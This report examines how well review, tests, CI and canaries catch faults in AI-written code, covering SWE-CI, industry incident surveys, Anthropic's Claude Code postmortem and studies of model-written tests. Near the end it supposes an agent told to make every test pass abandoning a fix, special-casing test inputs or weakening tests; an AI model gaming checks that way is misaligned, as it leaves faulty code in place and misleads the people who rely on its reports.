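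Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel, also applies a stricter standard than passing tests. Ehrenberg (2026) reported in July that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place, each producing a "tasteful" solution to 34.7 percent of tasks on a single try. The gap between that score and the 97 percent on SWE-bench Verified would overstate the effect of the stricter standard, because the tasks also differ. A panel of models judges the solutions, and maintainers might disagree with it. METR's experiment remains better evidence of what people would accept, though the models it tested are now old.

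### Many changes to the same code

A patch that barely passes the current tests can make later changes harder. SWE-bench can't measure this because each problem ends after one patch. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which an agent has to work with its own earlier code. It uses 100 stretches of development history, averaging 233 days and 71 commits, from 68 Python projects. The agent starts with the code from the beginning of a stretch and tries to pass the tests that accompany the human developers' version at the end.

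The work proceeds in up to 20 rounds. In each round, an architect agent reads the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, and a programmer agent edits the code to meet them. A separate system then runs the tests. The next round starts from the edited code, including any mistakes. The same model normally serves as both architect and programmer.

After each round, the agent's score is the share of the missing tests it has gained. If the original code passes 60 tests and the final human version passes 100, code that passes 80 scores 0.5. If the agent breaks so much that only 54 tests pass, it scores −0.1, because it has lost 6 of the original 60. The overall score is a weighted average:

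EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

Here aᵢ is the score after round i, and a γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. If γ is 1, an agent that scores 0.6 in each of three rounds ties with one that scores 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. If γ is 2, the improving agent gets 0.77 and the other still gets 0.6.

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight families: Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM, Qwen, MiniMax and Doubao. They counted the tasks in which an agent never caused a regression, a change that makes a previously passing test fail. Most models avoided regressions in less than a quarter of tasks, and only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half. A small chance of regression in each round can add up to a poor result over a whole task. If each of 20 rounds has an independent 7 percent chance of a regression, only about 23 percent of tasks will have none.

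These rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, because the benchmark barred the agents from running tests. Agents that can run tests may fix a regression before opening a pull request. CI could also block every regression counted, since each one makes a test fail. SWE-CI therefore measures how much faulty work reaches the gate more than how much gets through. But agents that break tested behaviour presumably break untested behaviour too. If tests cover four-fifths of what a program does and regressions are spread evenly, the tests will miss one regression in five.

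The benchmark results may also explain why such code can look good in review. On tasks the agents solved, 15 of the 20 models scored better than the human developers on Pylint, which checks things such as naming and line length. But all 20 scored worse on a maintainability index that penalises complicated logic, even though their patches were shorter.

Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same provider, and the gains were largest for models released in 2026. The models released since March are therefore likely to do better, but nobody appears to have published SWE-CI results for them.

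### Measurements from working companies

Benchmarks don't cover what happens after code is released, but DORA, a Google Cloud research programme, surveys software professionals about it. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on a survey from June and July 2025, in which 95 percent of respondents relied on AI. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) quotes the report's estimate that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses more AI will report both greater personal effectiveness and more instability in software delivery, which roughly means that releases fail or need rework more often.

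These findings rely on respondents' own accounts, and the association doesn't show that AI caused the instability. Teams under pressure to deliver might both use more AI and release less carefully. A trend is also hard to see because DORA changed how it reports effects. According to TechTarget, the 2024 survey linked every 25 percent increase in AI adoption to a 7.2 percent fall in stability, while the 2025 report expresses effects in standard deviations. DORA's newer publication on the return from investing in AI is a framework for calculating costs and benefits.

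*AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses records from the tools of 22,000 developers over two years. The developers work for customers of Faros, the report's publisher, which sells analytics to engineering departments. The report finds that 31 percent more pull requests are merged without any review. That figure is the increase in the number of unreviewed merges, not their share of all merges. For example, if unreviewed merges rose from 100 to 131 a month while all merges rose from 1,000 to 1,200, the unreviewed share would rise only from 10 to about 11 percent.

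A recorded review may not involve a person either. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* reports that an AI agent reviews 25 percent of pull requests. Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers, in which 47 percent said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those same agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

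Faros also reports that high AI adoption is associated with 58 percent more incidents a month and 243 percent more incidents per pull request. Its figures probably come from different kinds of average, such as one that gives every team equal weight regardless of size, so combining them is unreliable. Combining the two incident figures implies that the number of pull requests fell by more than half, while the bug figures, up 54 percent per developer and 29 percent per request, imply about 20 percent more requests per developer. Faros' *AI Engineering the Acceleration Whiplash* adds that one request can be linked to several incidents and that not every incident stems from the latest merge.

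Part of the rise in monthly incidents may come simply from teams merging more changes. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled, and the company reviewed its testing and rollback capacity as a result.

By contrast, CircleCI, which sells CI services, found signs of improvement in more than 22 million CI runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), published in the company's newsletter, reports that the success rate on main branches, the shared code into which teams merge, had recovered from a five-year low and that developers were repairing broken main branches sooner. This may mean that agents or the checks on them have improved, but a successful run shows only that the tests passed, not that the code was released without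 incidents.

### What managers attribute to AI

Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* summarises a survey of technology leaders by New Relic, which sells monitoring software. Respondents rated AI-written code higher than their own staff's code at review, but said it caused nearly twice as many critical problems once it ran. This fits SWE-CI's finding that AI-written code was tidy but complicated.

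However, New Relic compared AI-generated code with human code that a colleague had reviewed. Most teams in the study said they often released AI code without checking it line by line. The difference could come from who wrote the code, the missing review, or both, and a team deciding whether to restore human review would need to know which.

Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* reports a March 2026 survey of 500 US engineers and engineering leaders. The 89 percent are organisations that had at least one production incident related to AI. Qodo sells code-checking tools, and both it and New Relic gain customers if AI-written code appears to need more checking, though their figures may still be accurate.

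The question makes a high number likely. If incidents occur independently, a company that averages only 2.2 incidents per 10,000 agent-written changes has an 89 percent chance of at least one incident after releasing that many. That is about one incident per 4,500 changes, which may be higher or lower than the rate for the company's human programmers. Managers also decide what counts as AI-linked. Once agents write much of the code, most failures will involve some agent-written code, whether or not that code caused them.

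None of these surveys or company datasets links a failure to the specific agent-written change that caused it. To do that, a company would have to record who or what wrote each change, how it was reviewed, and which change engineers eventually blamed for each incident. It would then need human-written changes of similar size and risk in the same services for comparison.

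## A Claude Code bug that passed review, tests and internal use

In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, Anthropic explained why Claude Code, its coding agent, had worked worse for many users that spring. It traced the problem to three separate changes. One contained a bug that had passed human review, AI review, unit and end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The faults were in the program that surrounds the language model and decides what text the model receives with each request.

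### What the change did

When a user gives Claude Code a task, the model writes out its reasoning before it edits a file or runs a command. Claude Code normally sends this reasoning back with every later message, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic caches the computation from recent requests and can reuse it as long as the conversation begins with the same text. After a period of inactivity the cache expires, and Anthropic has to process the whole conversation again when the user sends the next message. This is slow and uses up much of the user's allowance. In an extreme case, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, the conversation could contain 900,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

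On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to reduce this cost. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once and then go back to sending the full record. Because of the bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn. Each of these requests instructed the API, the interface through which programs use the model, to keep only the latest block of reasoning.

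Suppose a programmer returns to an open session after a long lunch and asks the model to lower the discount threshold in an online shop. The model leaves the invoice program alone because another team is replacing it, but doesn't mention this in its reply. Two messages later, its context still shows which files it edited but not why it left out the invoice program, so it may edit that program after all. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The missing reasoning also stopped later requests from matching the cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after the release.

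Anthropic doesn't say whether a person or Claude wrote the faulty change. In January, a spokesperson said that Claude Code had written about 90 percent of its own code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). That doesn't mean there is a 90 percent chance that Claude wrote this change, because people may write more of the delicate parts themselves. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* says of a similar company-wide claim that the share depends heavily on which code one counts. The case is therefore evidence about the gates, but not about whether AI-written code has more bugs.

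### How it got past each gate

The fault depended on how Claude Code manages conversations, how the API handles the clearing instruction, and how the model uses its earlier reasoning. Someone reading only the changed lines could easily miss how these fit together. Anthropic also ran an AI reviewer, Code Review, on nearly every pull request. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, published earlier in March, the tool had raised the share of pull requests with substantive comments from 16 to 54 percent. A reviewer that comments more often can still miss a fault if it lacks the code needed to reveal it. Anthropic's customer documentation, *Code Review*, describes agents that examine a change in the context of the full codebase, but here the necessary code was spread over several repositories, which are separately stored projects.

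Anthropic hasn't published the unit tests, but the faulty program could have passed reasonable ones. On the first message after an idle hour, the correct program and the faulty one do the same thing. A test can reveal the bug only if it simulates the idle hour, sends at least two messages and checks that the second doesn't clear anything. An engineer testing whether the program clears old reasoning after an hour might stop at the first message.

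To catch this bug, an end-to-end test has to include the same idle hour and some measure of whether the work got worse. A model that has lost its reasoning can often finish a short task by rereading the files, so the test passes even though the work took longer. Anthropic had this problem in 2025, when three overlapping bugs made Claude's answers worse. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes".

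The postmortem doesn't define automated verification. In a July interview, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), members of the team described an environment in which Claude operates and tests Claude Code. If the verification in March worked similarly, a session without a long break would never have triggered the bug.

Internal use should have been a better gate, because staff leave sessions open while they eat or attend meetings. But two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One, which ran only inside Anthropic, changed how messages queued on the server. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning. This suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested public versions. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

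Anthropic calls stale sessions a corner case, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) estimates in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he spends more time in them than in recently started ones. He had 11 open as he wrote. One heavy user's experience doesn't show how common this is, but a team could count idle sessions in its own records before deciding that they don't need a test.

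### Three changes that looked like one decline

| Change | Active in 2026 | Who it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort, which makes the model reason less before it answers | 4 March to 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| Repeated clearing of reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Users of the same models who returned to a session after an hour |
| Limits on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

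Anthropic deliberately lowered the effort setting because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Internal evaluations had shown that medium effort produced slightly less intelligent but much faster responses, and Anthropic judged the loss acceptable. Users disagreed, and the company restored the higher setting.

On 1 April, a user with the default effort setting and a reopened session could have had two problems at once, while a colleague who had chosen high effort and always started new sessions would have had neither. Between 10 and 16 April, none of the three changes was active. The length limits then took effect on the same day that a new model, Opus 4.7, was released, so users could plausibly attribute any difference they noticed to the model. No single start date, model or type of session matched all the complaints.

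Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations and internal use didn't reproduce the problems. Sorting complaints by effort setting, program version and time since the last message might have separated the causes sooner. The company says the fixes were possible because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples.

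An outside user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ reports that she found that Claude was reading less before it edited and reasoning less deeply. The symptoms fit Anthropic's explanation, but they can't show how much each change contributed. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, also disputed part of her analysis. He explained in a post that a February update had hidden reasoning from the screen without reducing it. Missing text in a log therefore doesn't prove that the model reasoned less.

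### Testing the AI reviewer again

After finding the bug, Anthropic ran Code Review on the pull requests that had introduced it. When given the repositories needed for full context, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. An AI reviewer could therefore find the bug by reading the code, without running the program. Opus 4.7 was not yet public when Anthropic released the change, so this doesn't mean the company had ignored an available warning.

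The result is weak evidence about how much better the newer model is. Anthropic doesn't say how many times it ran each one. If both models found this bug in half of their attempts, a single run of each would produce this result a quarter of the time. The investigators also knew which pull requests were faulty and which repositories mattered, whereas a reviewer normally has to find the relevant code among all the company's repositories. Detecting one bug also doesn't show how often a model raises false alarms.

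Anthropic responded by letting the reviewer read additional repositories. It hasn't shown that this helps, because it hasn't reported whether Opus 4.7 also finds the bug without them. A better test would mix many past bugs with harmless changes, run each model several times with and without the additional repositories, and count both the bugs found and the false warnings.

The company has since started building such a collection. In the July interview, Cat Wu of the Claude Code team said that after an incident they add the responsible pull requests to the reviewer's evaluations, so that later versions must still catch them. This guards against known mistakes, but the collection can't include faults that nobody has noticed. The same limit applies to Cherny's June claim, quoted in Fortune's *Claude Code is writing all the code* (2026), that review by several Claude agents catches "pretty much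 every bug".

paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, offers a rough outside check. Models from other companies carried out 51 reviews of code that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of those reviews found at least one serious bug. But the serious bugs came from only about ten changes, 12 of the 29 reviews concerned a single large pull request, and some code changed between Claude's review and the later one. There was also no comparison with a second review by Claude, so the figures don't separate the benefit of a different model from that of another look. He suspects that copies of one model share blind spots, which experiments on AI-written tests examine more directly.

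### An instruction to write less

The length limits were part of the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code sends to the model. The limits were 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply unless the task needed more. Anthropic added them to shorten the output of Opus 4.7, which wrote more than its predecessor. It tested them internally for several weeks and found no regression in the evaluations it ran, so it released the limits on 16 April.

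During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The earlier tests had run for long enough but used too narrow a set of evaluations, and running the same set for another month would probably still have shown no drop.

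Some of the drop could be chance, since a team that runs many evaluations will see a few scores fall at random. But both models declined, which makes chance less likely, and removing one sentence had little downside. A code reviewer could hardly have told from reading the instruction whether it caused the drop. The clearing bug made the program do something its developers hadn't intended, whereas the instruction apparently worked as written and harmed coding performance as a side effect.

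### What a canary would have had to measure

All three changes might have passed a canary that monitored only failed requests and response times. Lower effort shortens response times, and shorter replies use less computation, so two of the changes would have looked like improvements. The third, the clearing bug, didn't make requests fail.

However, the bug should have affected the team's cache hit rate, which shows how often requests can reuse stored computation. In February, Willison (2026) quoted a Claude Code engineer as saying that the team has alerts on this rate and declares an incident if it is too low. Anthropic doesn't say whether an alert went off in March.

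An average could have hidden the drop. If the hit rate were normally 95 percent and fell to 20 percent for the 1 percent of requests in affected sessions, the overall rate would fall only to 94.25 percent. Something similar happened at another company, where an agent's average hit rate was 94 percent while some users faced very high costs, according to Hex's *Caching is all you need*.

A more sensitive measure would be the cache hit rate on the second message after an idle hour. The first message would miss the cache in both versions. On the second, the old version would usually reuse the computation from the first, while the faulty version would discard reasoning again and miss. A few dozen such sessions could reveal the difference, but a team would have to know in advance to look there. It could automatically break down its usual measures by session age, model and settings, though every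 extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm.

The canary would also have had to run for more than an hour, because the bug appeared only after a session on the new version had been idle that long. And it would have needed to include sessions in which the display experiment didn't suppress the bug.

For effort and reply length, the canary would have needed a measure of the work, such as how often users undo an edit or repeat a request. These signals are noisy, so detecting a small decline takes many sessions. Declines are even harder to detect in automated jobs, because nobody is there to complain. One commenter quoted by InfoQ, discussing a different Claude Code problem, warned that a drop in quality can go unnoticed until three tasks later. Withdrawing the faulty version also doesn't repair the code that users accepted from it.

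### Anthropic's promised changes and later results

Anthropic promised several repairs:

- More staff would use exactly the version that customers receive.
- Code Review would get access to additional repositories.
- Every change to the system prompt would undergo a broad set of evaluations for each model, with engineers continuing to test the effect of individual lines.
- New tools would make prompt changes easier to review, and new guidance would confine model-specific changes to the intended model.
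- Any change that might trade intelligence for something else would get a soak period (another name for bake time), more evaluations and a gradual rollout.

The last promise would clearly have covered the effort setting and the length limits. It might not have covered the clearing bug, because its developers expected that change to improve efficiency and leave later reasoning intact. A rule that applies only to changes somebody recognises as risky can miss this kind of mistake. A short soak period for every change would remove the need to judge which ones are risky, but it would slow down all the harmless ones.

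By July, the system prompt had separate versions for different models and a code owner, who must approve any change to it. When Wu was asked whether the team could be sure that a prompt change was an improvement, she answered, "We don't have complete confidence". She said the team was adding evaluations based on users' complaints.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a longer sequence of gates in place in October. Open findings from the AI reviewers now block a merge. A classifier decides whether a change needs approval from zero, one or two people, and some files always need a person's approval. New features start behind a flag and go to staff first. Releases then reach the "latest" channel before the "stable" one, which gives problems time to appear.

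Anthropic also reported that merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40 percent. The number of reverts could still have risen. For example, 5 percent of 1,000 merges is 50 reverts, and 3 percent of 2,000 is 60. The lower revert rate is encouraging, but Anthropic changed several gates and models during the year and hasn't published a comparison that isolates the effect of soak periods or gradual rollouts.

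A revert count also includes only faults that somebody notices and chooses to undo. Anthropic's goal is to reduce the time people spend on review without raising reverts or incidents, but a silent fault may raise neither for weeks. As people read less of the code, they may also find it harder to give a reviewer the context it needs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. If so, the team can't rely on anyone to know which other repository a change depends on, and the AI reviewer has to find it.

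## Experiments on tests written by the model that wrote the code

A second gate is useful only if it catches faults that the first one missed. Suppose that two gates each miss 10 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, the second gate also misses 10 percent of what got past the first, and 1 percent of all faults get through both. If the second gate instead misses 60 percent of what the first one missed, 6 percent get through. In general:

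share that escapes = share the first gate misses × share of those that the second also misses

Measuring each gate's miss rate separately doesn't show whether the gates miss the same faults. If the first gate misses 100 of 1,000 faults, the second could miss 60 of those 100, plus 40 of the 900 that the first gate caught. Both gates would then have a miss rate of 10 percent. A team that knew only those rates and assumed the gates' misses were independent would expect 10 faults to get past both gates, when 60 would.

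When one model writes both the code and its tests, the tests are likely to miss some of the code's errors, because one misreading of the request can affect both. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) applies this argument to AI reviewers. A reviewer that has only the code can look for inconsistencies in it, but has no separate statement of what the code should do. The argument is sound in principle, but experiments are needed to measure the effect.

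### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

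Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program they trusted.

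The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. If the programs failed independently, the chance that two or more fail on the same input would be:

P(two or more) = 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ = Π(1 − pᵢ) and P₁ = P₀ Σ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the failure rate of program i, P₀ is the chance that no program fails, and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. With the measured failure rates, the formula gives about 126 inputs in a million on which at least two programs fail. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

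About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer remembered only one of the two cases. The specification was clear on this point, so the programmers made the same mistake independently. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that ordinary testing removes individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions.

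The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. It showed that several versions together can be less reliable than they would be if they failed independently, though they may still be useful. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. The result is discouraging for AI-written code, because two runs of the same model have far more in common than the 27 students, whose backgrounds varied.

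### Tests before the code and tests after it

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how well tests written by models catch faults in code written by models. The experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini.

The researchers first collected faulty solutions. Each model wrote ten solutions to every task in three sets of Python problems: HumanEval+ (164 tasks), MBPP (974 basic tasks) and BigCodeBench (1,140 harder tasks that often need external libraries). The researchers ran the solutions against the benchmarks' own tests and kept those that gave a wrong output without crashing. They discarded any that failed more than half of the tests, because such faults are easy to find. If several faulty solutions to a task remained, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

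The models then wrote tests in two ways. In one, the conversation already contained the task and the faulty solution, as if the model had just written it, and the user asked for unit tests. In the other, the model started a new conversation and saw only the task. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty code and passed on the benchmark's correct solution.

Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14 percent of the faults, and tests written from the task alone detected 25 percent, so most faults escaped either way. All five models detected more faults when they wrote the tests without the code, by between 8 and 18 percentage points.

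These figures correspond to the second factor in the formula, because a model had already missed every fault in the collection while writing the code. If 10 percent of a model's solutions contained a fault of this kind, 8.6 percent would still be faulty after tests that follow the code, and 7.5 percent after tests that don't. However, the experiment can't separate shared error from difficulty, because some of the 75 faults might escape anybody's tests. To find out, the researchers would have to give the same faults to a tester who doesn't tend to make the same errors as the model.

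When the model received the task description in a new conversation, adding the faulty code lowered detection by 13 points on average. Giving it the code without the description lowered detection by only another 2 points. The models apparently relied on the code once they could see it and made little use of the description, which helps to explain the effect of order. On the MBPP tasks, even deliberately vague descriptions without the code led to better tests than a full description with it.

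Having the models do more work on their tests didn't help either. In one variant, the model questioned and revised its own tests. This raised the number written by Claude Haiku 4.5 from 4,374 to 7,789, but they still detected fewer faults than the smaller set written from the description alone. Tests written after step-by-step reasoning about the code also detected fewer faults than those from the description. The description-based tests often triggered the faulty behaviour less than the others did, but detected it more. This suggests that the problem lies mainly in the test oracles, since tests that followed the code often reached the fault but had the wrong expected output.

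The tasks are short, the models are small, and the researchers chose faults that are hard to detect. A larger model would probably catch more, as would any model tested on an unfiltered set of faults. But the filter also removed crashes, leaving faults that produce a wrong answer without an error. A canary that measures error rates would miss most of those too, so this later gate would do little to make up for the weak tests.

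### Misguided tests in real Java projects

Faulty code can mislead a model that did not write it. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models write tests for 318 faulty methods (named pieces of a program that each do one job). The methods came from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects that includes both the faulty and the corrected code. Two of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning, for 13 settings in total.

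The researchers ran every test on both versions of the code, which sorts the tests into four groups:

| On the faulty code | On the corrected code | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Doesn't reveal the fault |
| Fails | Passes | Finds the fault |
| Passes | Fails | Misguided |
| Fails | Fails | Expects something that neither version does |

Their main example is a method that checks whether two pieces of text are equal. Java can store text in several forms. A String never changes, while a StringBuilder can grow. The method should treat the two as equal if they contain the same characters. The faulty version, with shorter names, is:

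```
1  if (a == b) return true;
2  if (a == null || b == null) return false;
3  return a.equals(b);
```

Suppose a program calls the method with the String "abc" and a StringBuilder that also contains "abc". Line 1 checks whether a and b are the same object. They aren't, so the program moves on. Line 2 returns false if either text is missing, and neither is. Line 3 uses the comparison built into Java's Strings, which returns true only if the other object is also a String. A StringBuilder isn't one, so the method returns false even though the texts match.

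In the corrected version, line 3 runs only when both objects are Strings. For any other pair, an added line compares the characters themselves. Both contain a, b and c, so it returns true.

A model given the faulty version wrote a test that expects false for this pair. Given the corrected version, it wrote a test with the same inputs that expects true. Each test passes on the code the model saw, but the first is misguided, and the second would have found the fault.

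The average counts for each model setting show how often this happens:

| What the model received | Misguided tests | Tests that find the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 138 | 104 |
| Corrected code | 16 | 304 |
| Description derived from the faulty code | 113 | 187 |
| The same description and the faulty code | 146 | 122 |
| Description written after a search for mistakes | 87 | 230 |

The models wrote about 3,500 tests in each of the first two conditions, so most tests were neither misguided nor useful for finding the fault. The corrected code is included only for comparison, since a team that had it wouldn't need a test to find the bug.

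In the third condition, the model read the faulty code and wrote a specification of what the method should do. It then wrote tests in response to a second request, which included the specification in place of the method's code. This raised the number of fault-finding tests by 79 percent. Including the code alongside the specification removed most of the benefit, which agrees with Konstantinou and colleagues' findings. In the last condition, the model had to look for logical mistakes and missing checks before it wrote the specification, and it produced more than twice as many fault-finding tests as when it was given only the faulty code.

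A specification derived from faulty code can preserve the fault. Two people read 636 of these specifications from the last condition, half written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and half by Qwen3-Coder-Plus, and found that the original bug survived in 15 percent of Gemini's (48 specifications) and 21 percent of Qwen's. Those 48 accounted for more than half of the methods for which Gemini still wrote misguided tests.

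Counting methods instead of tests makes the two studies easier to compare. The models found the fault in 14 percent of the methods when they wrote tests from the faulty code, 23 percent when they used the simple specification, and 27 percent when they used the more careful one. These rates are close to the 14 and 25 percent in the Python experiment, although the languages, the models and the origin of the faults all differ. The faults in Defects4J come from existing projects, so reading faulty code is enough to mislead a model, even if the model didn't write it.

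More capable models may not solve the problem. The model settings that wrote the largest share of fault-finding tests from corrected code also tended to write the largest share of misguided tests from faulty code, with a correlation of 0.72. This is plausibly because a model that accurately works out what code does will also do so when the code is faulty. But the correlation is based on 13 settings of models from 2025, and newer models may be better at noticing when code contradicts its purpose.

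### Coverage and mutation score as gates

Many teams require a minimum level of coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. In the string example, three tests cover every line of the faulty method. One compares a text with itself, one compares a text with a missing one, and the third compares the String with the StringBuilder. If a model wrote the third test from the faulty code, all three pass and coverage is 100 percent, but the fault remains. In the Python experiment, line coverage was above 90 percent in nearly every combination of model and method, but the tests missed most of the faults.

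Mutation score, a stricter measure, is the share of small, deliberately planted faults that the tests catch. A tool might plant one by making line 3 return the opposite answer. The misguided test would catch that fault, because the altered line would return true where the test expects false. The test would therefore raise the score while requiring the code to keep its real fault.

Mutation testing also requires every test to pass before the tool plants artificial faults in the code. A test that exposes a real fault fails from the start, so the team has to leave it out. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) therefore consider the mutation score inapplicable when the code may already be faulty (*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*).

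The study repeats two older investigations of human-written tests, using more than 100,000 AI-written tests for the same 318 methods. When the models received correct code, branch coverage (how many of the alternative paths through the code the tests run) and mutation score both helped identify which model wrote better tests. Across the 13 settings, average branch coverage had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of real bugs detected, and the mutation score did equally well. When the models received faulty code, the correlation between coverage and detection was weak in every comparison.

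Even when the code was correct, the relationship was weak among test sets written by the same model, with most correlations for coverage below 0.2. This finding applies to a team that uses one coding agent and sets a coverage threshold for its tests. The threshold can still reveal code that no test runs, but 95 percent coverage is little reason to trust one test set over another with 85 percent.

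### Test files that check nothing

Some of the code agents put in test files can't fail when the answer is wrong. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026; not the group that created SWE-CI) analysed 5,000 agent runs on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. Six models produced 3,000 of the runs with the usual instructions, and four of those models produced the other 2,000 with instructions to write more or fewer tests.

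GPT-5.2 rarely wrote test files. The other five models' test files contained 44,196 statements that print a value and 8,796 assertions, about five prints per assertion. An assertion fails if a result differs from the expected one, while a print only displays the result. Suppose a shop's price function returns $150 for an order that should cost $135. Printing the price displays 150 without raising an error, so CI would count the file as a pass, and the mistake would be noticed only if the agent or someone else read the output.

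Writing more test files made little difference to the number of problems solved. With the usual instructions, GPT-5.2 created a test file for 2.4 percent of the problems and solved 359 of the 500. When instructed to write tests, it again solved 359, but it gained 27 problems and lost 27 others. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer problems when instructed not to create test files, but it read only about half as many tokens. None of the four models' changes was statistically significant. Kimi's true loss could still be as large as 6 percentage points, so the tests may have helped.

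The agents could also run the projects' existing tests throughout, and the benchmark scored each patch with its own tests, so the experiment doesn't measure how useful the new files would be to later maintainers. It does show that a pull request with several new test files may contain very few checks. A reviewer or an automated rule should therefore count assertions rather than files.

### How a misguided test blocks the repair

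A misguided test does further harm after the team merges it, because it can block a later fix. Suppose an agent writes the faulty string comparison and a test that expects false. Both pass CI, and the team merges them. Months later, a customer reports that the program fails to recognise a matching name, and a programmer corrects line 3. The method now returns true, so the old test fails and CI blocks the correction.

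The programmer has to decide whether the test or the correction is wrong. The test has passed on every build for months, which shows only that nobody has changed the behaviour, not that the behaviour is correct. An agent told to make every test pass could abandon the correction, or add a special case that keeps the old answer for the test's exact inputs. It could also change the test, which would be right here, but permission to change tests also lets an agent weaken good ones.

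The rates that Zhao and colleagues measured allow a rough estimate of the scale. Suppose a team adds 1,000 methods and 50 of them are faulty. If agents write the tests from the code, about seven of the faults would have a test that exposes them, and about ten would have a test that requires the faulty behavior. With the more careful specifications, those numbers would be about 14 and six or seven. Real projects could differ a great deal from Defects4J, but a large codebase could accumulate many tests that require faulty behavior before anyone tries to fix it.

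Keeping only the generated tests that pass on the current code makes this worse. A team might do this because more than a third of the tests in the study failed even on correct code. But if the current code is faulty, this rule discards every test that finds the fault and keeps every misguided one. In the study's first condition, it would discard the 104 useful tests and keep the 138 misguided ones.

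A better rule is to record with each test where its expected answer came from, such as a customer's requirement, a published tax table or only the code. If a correction makes a test fail and the test's answer came only from the code, the programmer knows the test is weak evidence. The agent can fill in this record, but somebody should check that the requirement it cites exists.

### Comparing the remedies

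Some remedies hide the faulty code from whoever writes the tests, and others bring in a different model or a person.

| Remedy | What it makes independent | What the code and tests can still share |
|---|---|---|
| The same model writes tests before the code | The tests can't copy a mistake in the code | The model's misreading of the request |
| A model writes tests from a specification | The same, if the specification didn't come from the code | Mistakes in the specification |
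| Another model writes the tests | The model | Common misconceptions, and the code's mistakes if the second model reads it |
| A person supplies the expected answers | The model and its reading of the request | Mistakes that people and models both make |

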